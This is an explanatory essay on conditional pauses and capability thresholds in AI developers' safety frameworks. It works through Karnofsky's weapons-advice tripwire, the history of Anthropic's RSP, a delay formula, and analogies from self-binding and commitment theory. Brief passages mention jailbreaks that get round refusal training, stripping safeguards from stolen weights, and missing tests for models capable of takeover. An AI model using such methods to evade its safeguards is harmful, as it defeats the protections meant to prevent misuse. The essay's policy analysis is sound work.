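# Capability thresholds and conditional pauses as a way to keep AI development moving

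## What a conditional pause is and where the idea came from

A conditional pause is a halt to the training or release of an AI model that begins only if the model reaches a defined level of dangerous ability before its developer has the safeguards to match. It ends when the safeguards are ready. An unconditional pause begins now or on a set date, regardless of the test results for current models. Since September 2023, several companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have promised in writing to make conditional pauses on roughly these terms.

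A conditional pause rests on an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place. Capability X is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer defines in advance and that calls for stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter on its use, protection against theft, or evidence that the model behaves as its makers intend. Anthropic publishes its commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. Early writers called all of these policies RSPs, but the general name is "safety framework", meaning a developer's published policy on severe risks.

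### One commitment, worked through

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of conditional pauses in 2023, gave a full example in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. He wrote his own example instead of copying a company's policy, so that commercial and legal aims would not make it less clear. The danger in his example is that a language model could serve as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise today, and very few of them would want to use it for harm. A model that gave expert advice to anyone who asked would greatly increase the number of people able to cause such harm.

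Karnofsky calls his threshold a "tripwire". A model reaches it when its coaching can give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In footnotes, he suggests that this person would probably have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean anything above 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with its trillions of dollars in lost output, as one point of reference.

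The figures are tentative, but they make a threshold less open to interpretation. Google DeepMind's first framework had a threshold for a model capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop known biological threats. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, observed that wording like this leaves a lot of room in deciding how to test for the capability. Two honest evaluators could read "significantly" differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same model. They would have less to disagree about if the threshold specified a budget, a period and a chance of success.

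The "then" half of the example has two requirements. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice, and may store it only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both are necessary because companies usually protect a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, and users find phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusals. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the refusal training, so a stolen model would be dangerous even if no user could jailbreak it.

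A developer that cannot meet these requirements must not release the model, or even keep it, until it can. The ban on keeping the model also restricts training. A company cannot safely build the model first and then decide whether it may have it, so Karnofsky infers that development would probably have to stop once warning signs showed the threshold was near.

If-then commitments are only worth having for certain risks. Karnofsky argues that if a cheap and quick measure would remove a danger, the developer should take it without setting a threshold. He reserves if-then commitments for dangers whose safeguards are expensive or take long to prepare, and that carry either a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The AI capability that creates the danger should also be one that might arrive fairly soon. Besides advice to novices on weapons,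 his candidates are help to state weapons programmes and state hacking operations, much cheaper mass persuasion, much faster discovery of software flaws, and the automation of AI research.

### Testing for the threshold, and stopping short of it

Developers run capability evaluations to learn whether a model is near a threshold. These test whether the model could do a dangerous task if it or its user tried. The ideal test for Karnofsky's example would give one group of novices a model and basic equipment, give a control group only the equipment, and count how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run this test, because success would mean a real weapon. Researchers can approximate it with harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. They can also have a human expert play the model over chat, see where the advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into questions for a quick automated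 test.

As of 2024 most evaluations were much easier than this, often just questions about biology or chemistry. A model that can't answer them is very unlikely to be able to coach a novice through the whole process of making the weapon, but answering them all doesn't show that a model can. For models that reach that stage, Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in practice, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still fall short of the threshold in the real world, but the developer would have no practical way left to check, so he thinks it should act as though the model had probably crossed the threshold.

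Test scores can understate or overstate a model's ability. A model may do badly because testers used poor prompts or withheld tools that a real attacker would have, or do well because it memorised similar problems in training. Developers therefore leave a safety margin by treating the condition as met when tests suggest the model is close to having the ability.

In the first version of its RSP, Anthropic (2023) promised to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken if methods had never improved. Anthropic also aimed to leave a safety margin by setting its tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected worrying capabilities. A model that just missed triggering one test would then reach at most two-thirds of the worrying level by the next, when training could stop.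 This calculation depends on knowing how far below the dangerous level a given test triggers. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise margin.

The 2023 policy also set out what Anthropic would do when a test triggered an alarm. If the security measures for the next level were already in place, the company would make sure they were active and continue training. If they were not, training would stop while staff worked out whether the alarm was false. Even after a false alarm, training would resume only once they had written better tests and amended the policy. If the alarm was real, training would stay halted until the company had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. If the model turned out to have passed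 the threshold already, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and a group including the chief executive and the head of information security would consider deleting them.

### What stops: training, release or internal use

A "pause" can mean a halt to training, internal use or release, and a company can promise one without the others. A halt to training addresses the danger that a model could be stolen once it exists, while a halt to release addresses the danger that customers could misuse it. A promise to halt only release would still allow staff to use a finished model for months to write code or run experiments.

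Anthropic built the distinction into its scheme of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards that grow stricter at each level. The company modelled the scheme loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. "Containment" measures had to be ready before the company trained or stored a model, and "deployment" measures before anyone used it, employees included. In outline, the 2023 scheme looked like this:

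| Level | Ability that calls for it | Before training or storing the model | Before anyone uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No plausible risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous ability, too unreliable to be of practical use | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for ASL-3 warning signs | Usage rules, refusal training, channels for reporting misuse |
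| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse over search engines and textbooks, or low-level autonomy | Security that makes theft unlikely for criminals and terrorists and expensive for states | Attempts by experts to break the safeguards, automatic detection of misuse, controls on staff use |
| ASL-4 and above | Left undefined, with a promise to define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models | Left undefined | Left undefined |

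Anthropic classified Claude 2, then its current model, as ASL-2. It promised, for every ASL level, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safeguards for that level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

OpenAI's first framework set different conditions for halting deployment and halting development. It graded models as low, medium, high or critical in each area of risk. A model still graded high after safeguards could not be deployed, but the company could keep developing it, since only a critical grade stopped development. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, later adopted a framework that restricts deployment when protection against misuse is weak and pauses further development when security is weak.

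By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions only for deployment, and Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development. The count includes some vague conditions. NVIDIA was counted for mentioning mechanisms to pause development "when necessary", without saying when that would be. Microsoft was more specific, writing that it would pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate.

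### Origins, 2023 to 2024

The idea took shape in 2023 at ARC Evals, a group within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that tested models for dangerous abilities. The group became independent that December under the name METR. Much of the thinking came from the researcher Paul Christiano, with Karnofsky among those who helped to frame it. Anthropic, which had consulted the group, published the first framework on 19 September 2023. A week later the group published its own general account, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which asks a developer to settle five things:

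- Limits: which findings about dangerous abilities would show that it is unsafe to go on scaling up?
- Protections: which safeguards are necessary to contain the risk?
- Evaluation: what procedures will catch the early warning signs in time?
- Response: if a model passes the limits and the safeguards cannot quickly catch up, is the developer prepared to pause?
- Accountability: how can others check that the developer is doing what it promised, and what prevents rushed or hidden changes to the policy?

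Karnofsky's weapons example includes the first four, but he treats accountability as a separate problem. The early company frameworks also had few provisions for accountability. OpenAI's and Anthropic's provided for informing the board, and both companies said they intended to bring in outside auditors.

METR presented RSPs as a first step that cautious companies could take on their own, and expected that voluntary promises would not be enough. In October 2023 it revised its page because readers had worried that the page would seem to rate conditional pauses as highly as an immediate worldwide pause, if one could be reliably achieved. Views on this varied within METR. Its model policy and Anthropic's policy both contained an escape clause, which releases a company from its promise under stated conditions.

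Other companies soon published similar frameworks. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework before governments and companies met in Seoul in May 2024, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records. Google DeepMind's was the loosest of the three. It named thresholds and listed possible safeguards, but let the company decide case by case which safeguard went with which threshold. If a model reached the test level too early, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

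At the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments secured a common, voluntary version of the promise from sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, taking advice from their home governments "as appropriate". The full text, reproduced in the policy database AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also lets them judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed.

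Supporters of conditional pauses argue that such a promise lets development continue because it imposes little burden until the danger appears. Meanwhile, they say, it acts as a forcing function, a requirement that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off, in this case building safeguards early. Critics answer that the promise mainly serves the developer, who writes it, judges whether its conditions have been met and can rewrite it. The disagreement depends largely on whether self-binding can work here, that is, whether a company can limit its own future choices firmly enough to resist later temptation and earn others' trust. Anthropic, the first to adopt a framework, has since dropped its pause promise, as Firstpost reported in February 2026.

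## The case that conditional pauses let development continue

The people who designed conditional pauses wanted AI development to continue. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that more dangerous models would probably also be more useful, and that its goal was "not to prohibit development" but to make the models safe to use. Paul Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that developers should plan seriously for a pause while aiming never to need one. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a long voluntary pause had not been a core goal of the project.

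Supporters argue that a company can accept a conditional pause and keep building stronger models, perhaps sooner than it otherwise could. The strength of this argument depends on which alternative the conditional pause is compared with.

### No halt below the threshold

A conditional pause lets development continue until a test gives warning. METR argued in 2023 that, if the tests are accurate, development should halt where dangerous abilities appear and continue where the worry was overblown. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued that if language models never reach the abilities that trigger a pause, the policy will never restrict them.

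This also makes the promise easier to obtain. Hubinger observed that companies and governments give up possible future value much more readily than value they already have. A rule about a model nobody has built doesn't interrupt current work, as a halt today would. When Anthropic announced its policy, it assured customers that their use of Claude would not change, and compared the rule to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a product. Even during a pause, its business partners would keep the models they already had.

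*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls on governments to write the same principle into law. Strict requirements would take effect automatically if AI advanced fast and relax if progress slowed.

The rule takes work even before any halt. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive reported that he spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on the policy for three months and that a co-founder spent half. The tests also require staff and computing power.

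The safety margin can also delay development. Amodei estimated that available computing power was growing eightfold a year. At that pace, a developer would need about ten months to cover the sixfold margin in Anthropic's 2023 policy, or less if its training methods also improved. A company whose safeguards were not ready might therefore have to stop as much as ten months before its model became dangerous.

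### Safeguards as the way to keep scaling

Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that the rule could force it to stop training for a time. But the company argued that the rule also gave it a direct incentive to solve safety problems, as a way to "unlock further scaling". Scaling here means any broad increase in a model's abilities, whether from more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic repeated the argument in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's call for such policies.

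The rule stops a company from releasing a new model while its security project runs a year late, so managers who want the model released have a reason to give the security team more people. Amodei advised other companies to write safety measures into their product and research plans, and to make clear that a missed safety deadline would affect both training and shipping. He said that several of Anthropic's teams, including security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), had needed to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3 models.

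The rule also gives the company a timetable. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes how a company that expects a dangerous ability in a given number of years can work back from that date to the staff it needs now. METR added that having to write down its thresholds makes a developer decide which tests and protections are most urgent.

A company could do all this planning without promising to pause, but the promise adds a penalty for falling behind. Karnofsky didn't think the penalty had to be severe. By his 2026 account, the forcing function depended on companies working hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had publicly linked to safety, and never on ironclad commitments.

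If the safeguards are late, the pause itself should speed them up. Hubinger expected a company blocked from scaling to move resources to the missing safety work. Anthropic also hoped for a "race to the top". If every leading developer needed strong safeguards before releasing its next model, they would compete to build them. Both arguments assume that a company finds it easier to build the safeguards than to relax the rule.

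Another reason Anthropic gave to keep developing up to the threshold is that the strongest models at one safety level can help build the safeguards for the next. In February 2026, it said its plans included using AI to search its development records for security threats and attacking its own safeguards with methods that would probably be heavily automated.

Researchers could still use existing models for safety work during an unconditional pause, so a conditional pause adds only the help of models built between now and the threshold. These models can also speed up the research that brings the threshold closer. They shorten the wait for safeguards once development pauses only if they take more months off the safety work than off the time left before the threshold.

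### One rule for people who disagree about the risk

Karnofsky and METR promoted conditional pauses as a rule that people could accept without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. METR had in mind both people who consider AI extremely dangerous and want a moratorium, and people who think it is too early to worry and that developers must build more advanced systems to understand the threat.

People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can adopt the same rule without first settling who is right, because its restrictions depend on later test results. Someone who expects such models next year expects the rule to bring in strong safeguards then, while someone who expects none for decades, if ever, expects it to require little more than some testing. Karnofsky listed this compromise first among the benefits in his primer.

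The idea also appeals to people who fear human extinction. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, an essay for *Time* magazine, raises the question of whether the world must pause already, given that AI can also do a lot of good. It quotes Yann LeCun, then AI chief at Meta, who compared the extinction debate to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. But it also warns that after one more breakthrough, a few months of training might be enough to produce human-level AI. It therefore calls for rules to be in place beforehand and recommends if-then commitments as part of the answer.

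Hubinger hoped for similar agreement with advocates of open-source models, since the rule would leave less capable models alone.

People who endorse the same "if X, then Y" rule can still disagree by years about when X will happen, or about who has to prove that a model falls short of X. Karnofsky conceded in the primer that tests will probably never fully rule out a dangerous ability. He also thought the framework was unlikely to seem cautious enough to people who see the risk as huge and imminent.

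Christiano supported the rule despite sharing some of their doubts. He thought the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared, and that a lasting, enforced global pause that also covered hardware would reduce risk more than even very good company policies. But he expected such a pause to be politically difficult and very costly, and he judged the risk at the time low enough that a company with a good plan for detecting danger could defensibly continue. The conditional pause was his second choice, one that people who would never accept an immediate pause could also support.

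### A pause with a stated end

Hubinger addressed his essay to people campaigning for a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter asking developers to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months. Hubinger reasoned that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it. He argued that they should press companies and governments to write that condition into their policies, which would give developers something definite to achieve. Someone with no such condition wants a stop, which Hubinger considered unrealistic for the time being. He added that even a stop would be easiest to bring about through the same kind of policy, with conditions nobody could meet.

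If a pause ends when a stated condition is met, the developer can work towards meeting it. A six-month pause ends on the same day whether or not anyone has solved the problem that prompted it, and a pause with no end date or condition gives the developer no target.

However, nobody could yet specify the condition for ending a pause on the most dangerous models. Hubinger wanted policies to explicitly leave a gap for safety tests of models capable of taking over, because no adequate tests existed. He hoped progress in interpretability would fill it. METR wrote that for AI that could cause human extinction, a developer might have to promise to pause indefinitely, until the science of safety had advanced far enough.

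A developer can also make a pause too easy to end. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a commitment to halt development that applies only until the company has specified safeguards for its "Critical" level. The company doesn't have to show that the safeguards are sufficient.

One reader replied to Hubinger defending the open letter. The reader objected to presuming that a pause will be temporary, since it may turn out that nobody knows how to make the next generation of systems safe. The reader also pointed out that a company pausing until it believes things are safe faces the same competitive pressures that drove it to scale, and wanted developers to show outside bodies that scaling was safe before resuming.

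Hubinger also wanted governments to make these policies compulsory, so he and the reader differed mainly over what should happen in the meantime. The reader wanted development to wait until someone had shown it was safe, while Hubinger would let it continue until a test showed warning signs.

### Three meanings of "faster"

The claim that conditional pauses keep development moving can mean that development would go faster than under an unconditional pause, faster than if companies began work on safeguards only once danger appeared, or faster than if they had no policy at all.

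A conditional pause should let more development continue than an unconditional one because developers can keep working below the threshold. Stating what would end the pause also helps, at least when developers know how to meet that condition. Broad agreement on the conditional rule helps less directly, by making it a realistic alternative when some people are demanding an immediate halt.

A company that can't scale further until its safeguards are ready has a reason to start work on them early. This supports the comparison with a late start, as does help from existing models if it speeds up the safety work enough. None of these arguments shows that a company with a conditional pause will move faster than one with no policy.

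### A worked example

A simple formula helps to separate the comparisons. All the figures in this example are illustrative. Let *s* be the month in which a developer starts work on its safeguards, *L* the number of months the work takes, and *T* the month in which its models reach the threshold. The safeguards are ready in month *s* + *L*, so the developer has to wait for

delay = max(0, *s* + *L* − *T*)

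months. The maximum is there because the delay can't be negative. A developer whose safeguards are ready early simply carries on. For simplicity, the formula treats the halt to training and the halt to release as one.

Suppose the safeguards take 12 months to build. The delay then depends on when the work starts and when the threshold arrives:

| Work on safeguards starts | Threshold reached | Safeguards ready | Delay |
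|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | Month 18 | Month 18 | None |
| Month 18 | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |

A developer that starts only when it reaches the threshold waits the full 12 months, however late the threshold comes. Each month of head start shortens that wait by a month, up to 12. Supporters have this shorter wait in mind when they call the promise a forcing function. But the benefit comes from starting early, so the promise deserves credit only to the extent that it made the developer start sooner than it otherwise would have.

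No developer knows *T* in advance. Amodei stressed in 2023 that AI's overall improvement was predictable but the arrival of a particular skill was not. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to come in month 12, 18 or 24. A company that starts its 12 months of work on safeguards in month 6 waits six months in the first case and not at all in the others, an average of two months. To be sure of no delay, a company must start 12 months before the earliest plausible date, and it may spend money on safeguards that it won't need for years.

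Starting early helps much less when the safeguards take far longer to build than the warning allows. Karnofsky described such a case in February 2026. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds calling for protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or putting so much into security that the effect would be similar. If the work takes five years and starts today, and the threshold arrives in two, the formula gives a delay of three years, compared with five if the work started only at the threshold.

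Faster AI progress would make such waits more likely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers a future in which AI systems automate AI research and companies train and deploy stronger models in quicker succession than ever before. Models would then reach thresholds sooner, and developers would have to speed up their work on safeguards by as much. The paper's proposals for policymakers include making continued development conditional on adequate safety measures and limiting how far capabilities may increase in a given period. In 2023, Christiano suggested that governments might limit how fast training compute grows. Such a limit moves *T* later, so developers progress more slowly before the threshold but halt for less time when they reach it.

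The same arithmetic applies to an unconditional pause that begins today, lasts *P* months and delays the threshold by *P* months. A model that meets the threshold and has its safeguards then arrives in month max(*T* + *P*, *s* + *L*). Under a conditional pause, it arrives in month max(*T*, *s* + *L*), which is never later if *s* and *L* are the same under both pauses.

Suppose a developer starts building safeguards in month 6 and finishes them in month 18. If its model would also reach the threshold in month 18, a six-month unconditional pause delays the finished model to month 24. If the model would reach the threshold in month 12, the pause causes no delay, because the safeguards won't be ready until month 18 anyway.

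An unconditional pause could even produce a safeguarded model sooner if it made the company start on safeguards at once. With the threshold due in month 12, a three-month halt and an immediate start would produce a safeguarded model in month 15, whereas the company that started its safeguards in month 6 would still finish in month 18. The conditional pause is therefore reliably faster only if safety work starts just as promptly without a halt.

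Christiano also warned of a risk that if Western developers stopped large training runs while manufacturers kept making chips, development might catch up quickly afterwards because more hardware would be available. This also implies that an unconditional six-month pause could set development back by less than six months. One reply to Christiano disputed the idea of catch-up growth, saying that the research group AI Impacts had found no historical parallel for it.

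### Faster than with no policy at all

A developer with no policy can release its model in month *T* without waiting for safeguards. Its delay is zero, and a developer with a conditional pause can't have a shorter one, whatever the values of *s* and *L*. This is consistent with Christiano's view that policies like Anthropic's reduce risk partly by making a pause more likely if safeguards can't be ready quickly enough. A conditional pause can let a company develop faster than it would with no policy only if the company gains time in some way the formula doesn't include.

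A pause could save time overall by preventing an accident or public backlash that would have stopped development for longer. Suppose a developer waits six months for safeguards because its model reached the threshold early, and that releasing the model without them would carry a 20 percent chance of an accident after which governments halted its work for three years. That risk amounts to an average delay of 7.2 months. If the safeguards remove it entirely, the six-month wait is worthwhile for speed alone. If they only halve it, they prevent an average of 3.6 months of delay, and the company ends up slower.

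Christiano guessed that a very good policy, effectively carried out, could cut the risk of catastrophe perhaps tenfold. In this example, a tenfold cut would save about six and a half months, barely more than the wait. The argument is much stronger when the safeguards are ready on time, because there is no delay. Even a small reduction in the chance of a long halt then leaves the company ahead, as long as it saves more time than the testing and safety work took from other projects. But a company's own safeguards can't prevent an accident at a rival, which might provoke the same backlash against the whole industry.

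The company could also gain time if outsiders rewarded the promise. A customer, investor or government might deal more readily with a developer that had promised not to release a dangerous model without safeguards. If the resulting money, computing power or permission to operate sped up its work by more than six months, the developer in the example would gain time overall, even if an accident was never likely.

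## Why limiting one's own choices can widen them

Customers, investors and governments have reason to reward a developer's promise to pause only if they expect the developer to keep it. But when the developer reaches the threshold, it will have a powerful new model to sell, and it may already have collected any reward for the promise. Economists and political theorists have worked on this problem since the 1950s. Their answer is self-binding, also called commitment or precommitment.

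### Ulysses and the house buyer

*Ulysses Revisited* (2000), a chapter by the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, examines situations in which having fewer options is better, or as Elster puts it, "sometimes less is more". He treats these as exceptions, since most people would rather have more money, a wider choice of jobs and earlier rewards. The classic example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him however much he begs. The ropes let him hear the song and survive, when otherwise he would have to either stop his ears and miss it or listen and die.

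Ulysses protects himself from a state of mind he can foresee, and he would need the ropes even if nobody else cared what he did. Other people bind themselves to influence what others do. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, calls the first kind nonstrategic precommitment and the second strategic. An AI developer could have both motives. Its founders may not trust themselves to resist commercial pressure later, and they may also want outsiders to trust the company now.

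The American economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, used the sale of a house to explain the strategic kind of self-limitation. A buyer thinks the house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows how much the buyer values the house, so he doesn't believe the buyer's refusal to pay more. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. Once the seller sees the bet, he can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

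The forfeit has to be big enough. If it were only $2,000, the seller could hold out for almost $18,000, because the buyer would still come out slightly ahead by paying. The buyer also needs a third party who won't cancel the bet. Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if they refused, which would leave them with nothing. A buyer who bet with many people would be harder to release, since the seller would have to find and pay them all.

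In the house sale, the buyer binds himself against the seller. A promise binds someone for the other party's benefit, and people need one whenever an agreement leaves one side tempted to cheat later. Schelling's extreme case is a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence but cannot make the promise believable. He might have to commit a crime in front of his captor, so that the captor could blackmail him if he talked. Companies can make believable promises more easily because the law lets others sue them. Schelling wrote that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise." Being open to lawsuits looks like a burden, but without it nobody could safely lend to companies or sign contracts with them.

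In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled having the idea as a graduate student and then watching negotiators act on it for five years while he worked on the Marshall Plan and other foreign aid.

### Plans that are best only in advance

A promise can be hard to keep even when the person who made it is sensible, well informed and wants what everyone else wants. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, 1977) shows why with the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, and announces that it will not pay for dams. But once people have built there, dams are the cheapest way to protect them. People can foresee this, so they build, and the government pays. It would have done better if it had been unable to change its mind, or had banned the houses.

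Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it. A government that decided case by case would therefore never grant a patent, and inventors would soon notice and stop inventing.

Kydland and Prescott called a policy consistent if the government's choice in each period is the best one available, given what people have already done and that it will choose the same way later. People act on their guess about what the government will choose, but when the government makes that choice, it treats their actions as fixed. A plan made in advance can take account of how the later choice affects the earlier guess. The two approaches give the same result only if people's early decisions don't depend on what they expect, or if those decisions don't affect the outcome.

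Their main application was inflation. In their simplified economy,

unemployment = *u*\* + *λ* × (expected inflation − actual inflation),

where *u*\* is the normal rate of unemployment and *λ* is a positive number. Once people have formed their expectations, a government can push unemployment below normal by letting prices rise faster than they expected. But people learn to expect this, expected inflation catches up with actual inflation, and the bracket returns to zero. The country ends up with normal unemployment and high inflation. A government that could not break a promise of stable prices would have the same unemployment without the inflation.

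Kydland and Prescott stressed that such policymakers need not be "stupid or evil", or short-sighted. Each chooses the best option available at the time. Economists now call this the time-consistency problem, and the two shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for their work on it.

A developer that promises a conditional pause is in the same position as the government. Before the threshold, the promise may earn it contracts, investment or lighter regulation. By the time it reaches the threshold, it has already received those benefits, and only the losses from pausing are still to come. A company could sincerely intend in 2023 to pause at the threshold, then decide against it in 2026 even though its aims hadn't changed.

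### Binding oneself and binding others

Kydland and Prescott thought their argument applied to constitutions too. Workers who controlled a country's government might choose a constitution that stopped them from seizing the wealth of the rich. The rich would then save and invest more, and wages would rise.

Many writers have described constitutions as ropes that a people ties around itself in a sober moment. One of the earliest was the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, whom Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes on the kings of Persia. Their subjects worshipped them as gods, but even the kings could not repeal a law once it was established. Spinoza's source is chapter 6 of the Book of Daniel, where this practice does harm. Daniel's rivals persuade King Darius to sign a decree that they know Daniel will break. Darius spends the day looking for a way to save him, finds none, and has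 to throw him to the lions.

The rivals used the king's inability to change his mind against someone else. Elster came to think that much constitution-making works like this. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, he described changing his view after the historian Jens Arup Seip objected, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of a constitution. He noted that Ulysses tied himself to the mast but also put wax in the rowers' ears.

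The thesis *Ulysses Rebound* names two standard objections to constitutional self-binding, the "binding-others problem" and the "non-bindingness problem", which is that a people able to bind itself can usually undo the binding. Both objections apply to companies. A board that adopts a safety framework limits what future managers and staff may do, and the same board can normally amend it. *Ulysses Rebound* replies that whether someone is committed often lies outside that person's control. For a company, this suggests looking for constraints controlled by others, such as courts, lenders or regulators.

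Somebody still has to decide when to keep such commitments. Krzysztof Pelc, a professor of international relations at Oxford, likes to ask his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to keep him tied up or the one now begging for release. *Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc 2026), an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, adapts the question from a lecture on the politics of self-binding. A developer's staff would face the same question if, when a model reached a capability threshold, their chief executive told them that circumstances had changed and the old rule no longer made sense.

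### The English Crown and its lenders

The best-known historical case of a limit that widened someone's choices concerns the kings of England. Under the Stuarts, who came to the throne in 1603, the Crown was chronically short of money and treated its creditors badly. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent interest. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders did not get their money back until 1628. James also sold the title of baronet for £1,095, promising to create only a fixed number. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

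North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that kings behaved like this because nothing stopped them, and that it left them poorer. In 1688 the English government owed about £1 million, or 2 to 3 percent of national income. It could borrow only small sums for short periods, at 6 to 30 percent interest, while Holland was borrowing £5 million long-term at 4 percent.

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and took away much of the Crown's freedom to act. To change the terms of a loan, the Crown now needed the consent of Parliament, which represented people with money to lend. Only Parliament could raise new taxes, and it won the right to audit how the government spent them. Kings could no longer dismiss judges at will. From 1694, the new Bank of England managed the government's loans, and it could not lend to the Crown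 without Parliament's approval.

By 1697 the government's debt, which paid for a war against France, had reached £16.7 million, around 40 percent of national income. By 1720 the debt was more than fifty times its 1688 level. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 percent at the end of the decade, and to 3 percent by the 1730s. North and Weingast reasoned that lenders must have become more confident of being repaid, since the government was borrowing far more at lower rates.

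They also explained why a king's wish to keep a good name had not been enough to make him repay. A ruler who hopes to borrow again has a reason to repay, but a ruler fighting for survival cares much less about next year's loans. Rulers also tended to default when another source of money became available. Edward I, for example, seized the wealth of England's Jews after Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. Institutions that made default difficult constrained rulers when concern for reputation was weakest.

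Other historians dispute how quickly the reward came and whether the constitution caused it. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. British rates rose and fell with Dutch ones, which suggests causes outside the English constitution. Britain's rates were no lower than those of European countries with weaker property protection, and it owed less per head than Holland until about 1780. Their earlier paper, also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, reported that the extra interest lenders charged for the risk of British debt rose in the decades after the revolution, and concluded that financial markets do not reward such reforms in the short run.

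Evidence from private markets also counts against a sudden change. Sussman's *Financial Developments in London* cites a 1996 study by Clark, which found that the revolution had no significant effect on the return to capital. The political scientist Stasavage re-examined the argument that credibility comes from the number of bodies able to block a change, and found that the number and other factors together explained more of the history than the number alone.

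These criticisms weaken the claim about interest rates most. The rise in the debt is harder to dismiss, since the Stuarts had also fought wars and had never managed to borrow on this scale. But a government that borrows at 14 percent has not yet won its lenders' confidence. The safest conclusion is that the limits helped the Crown borrow more within a few years, and that cheap credit took decades and had other causes as well.

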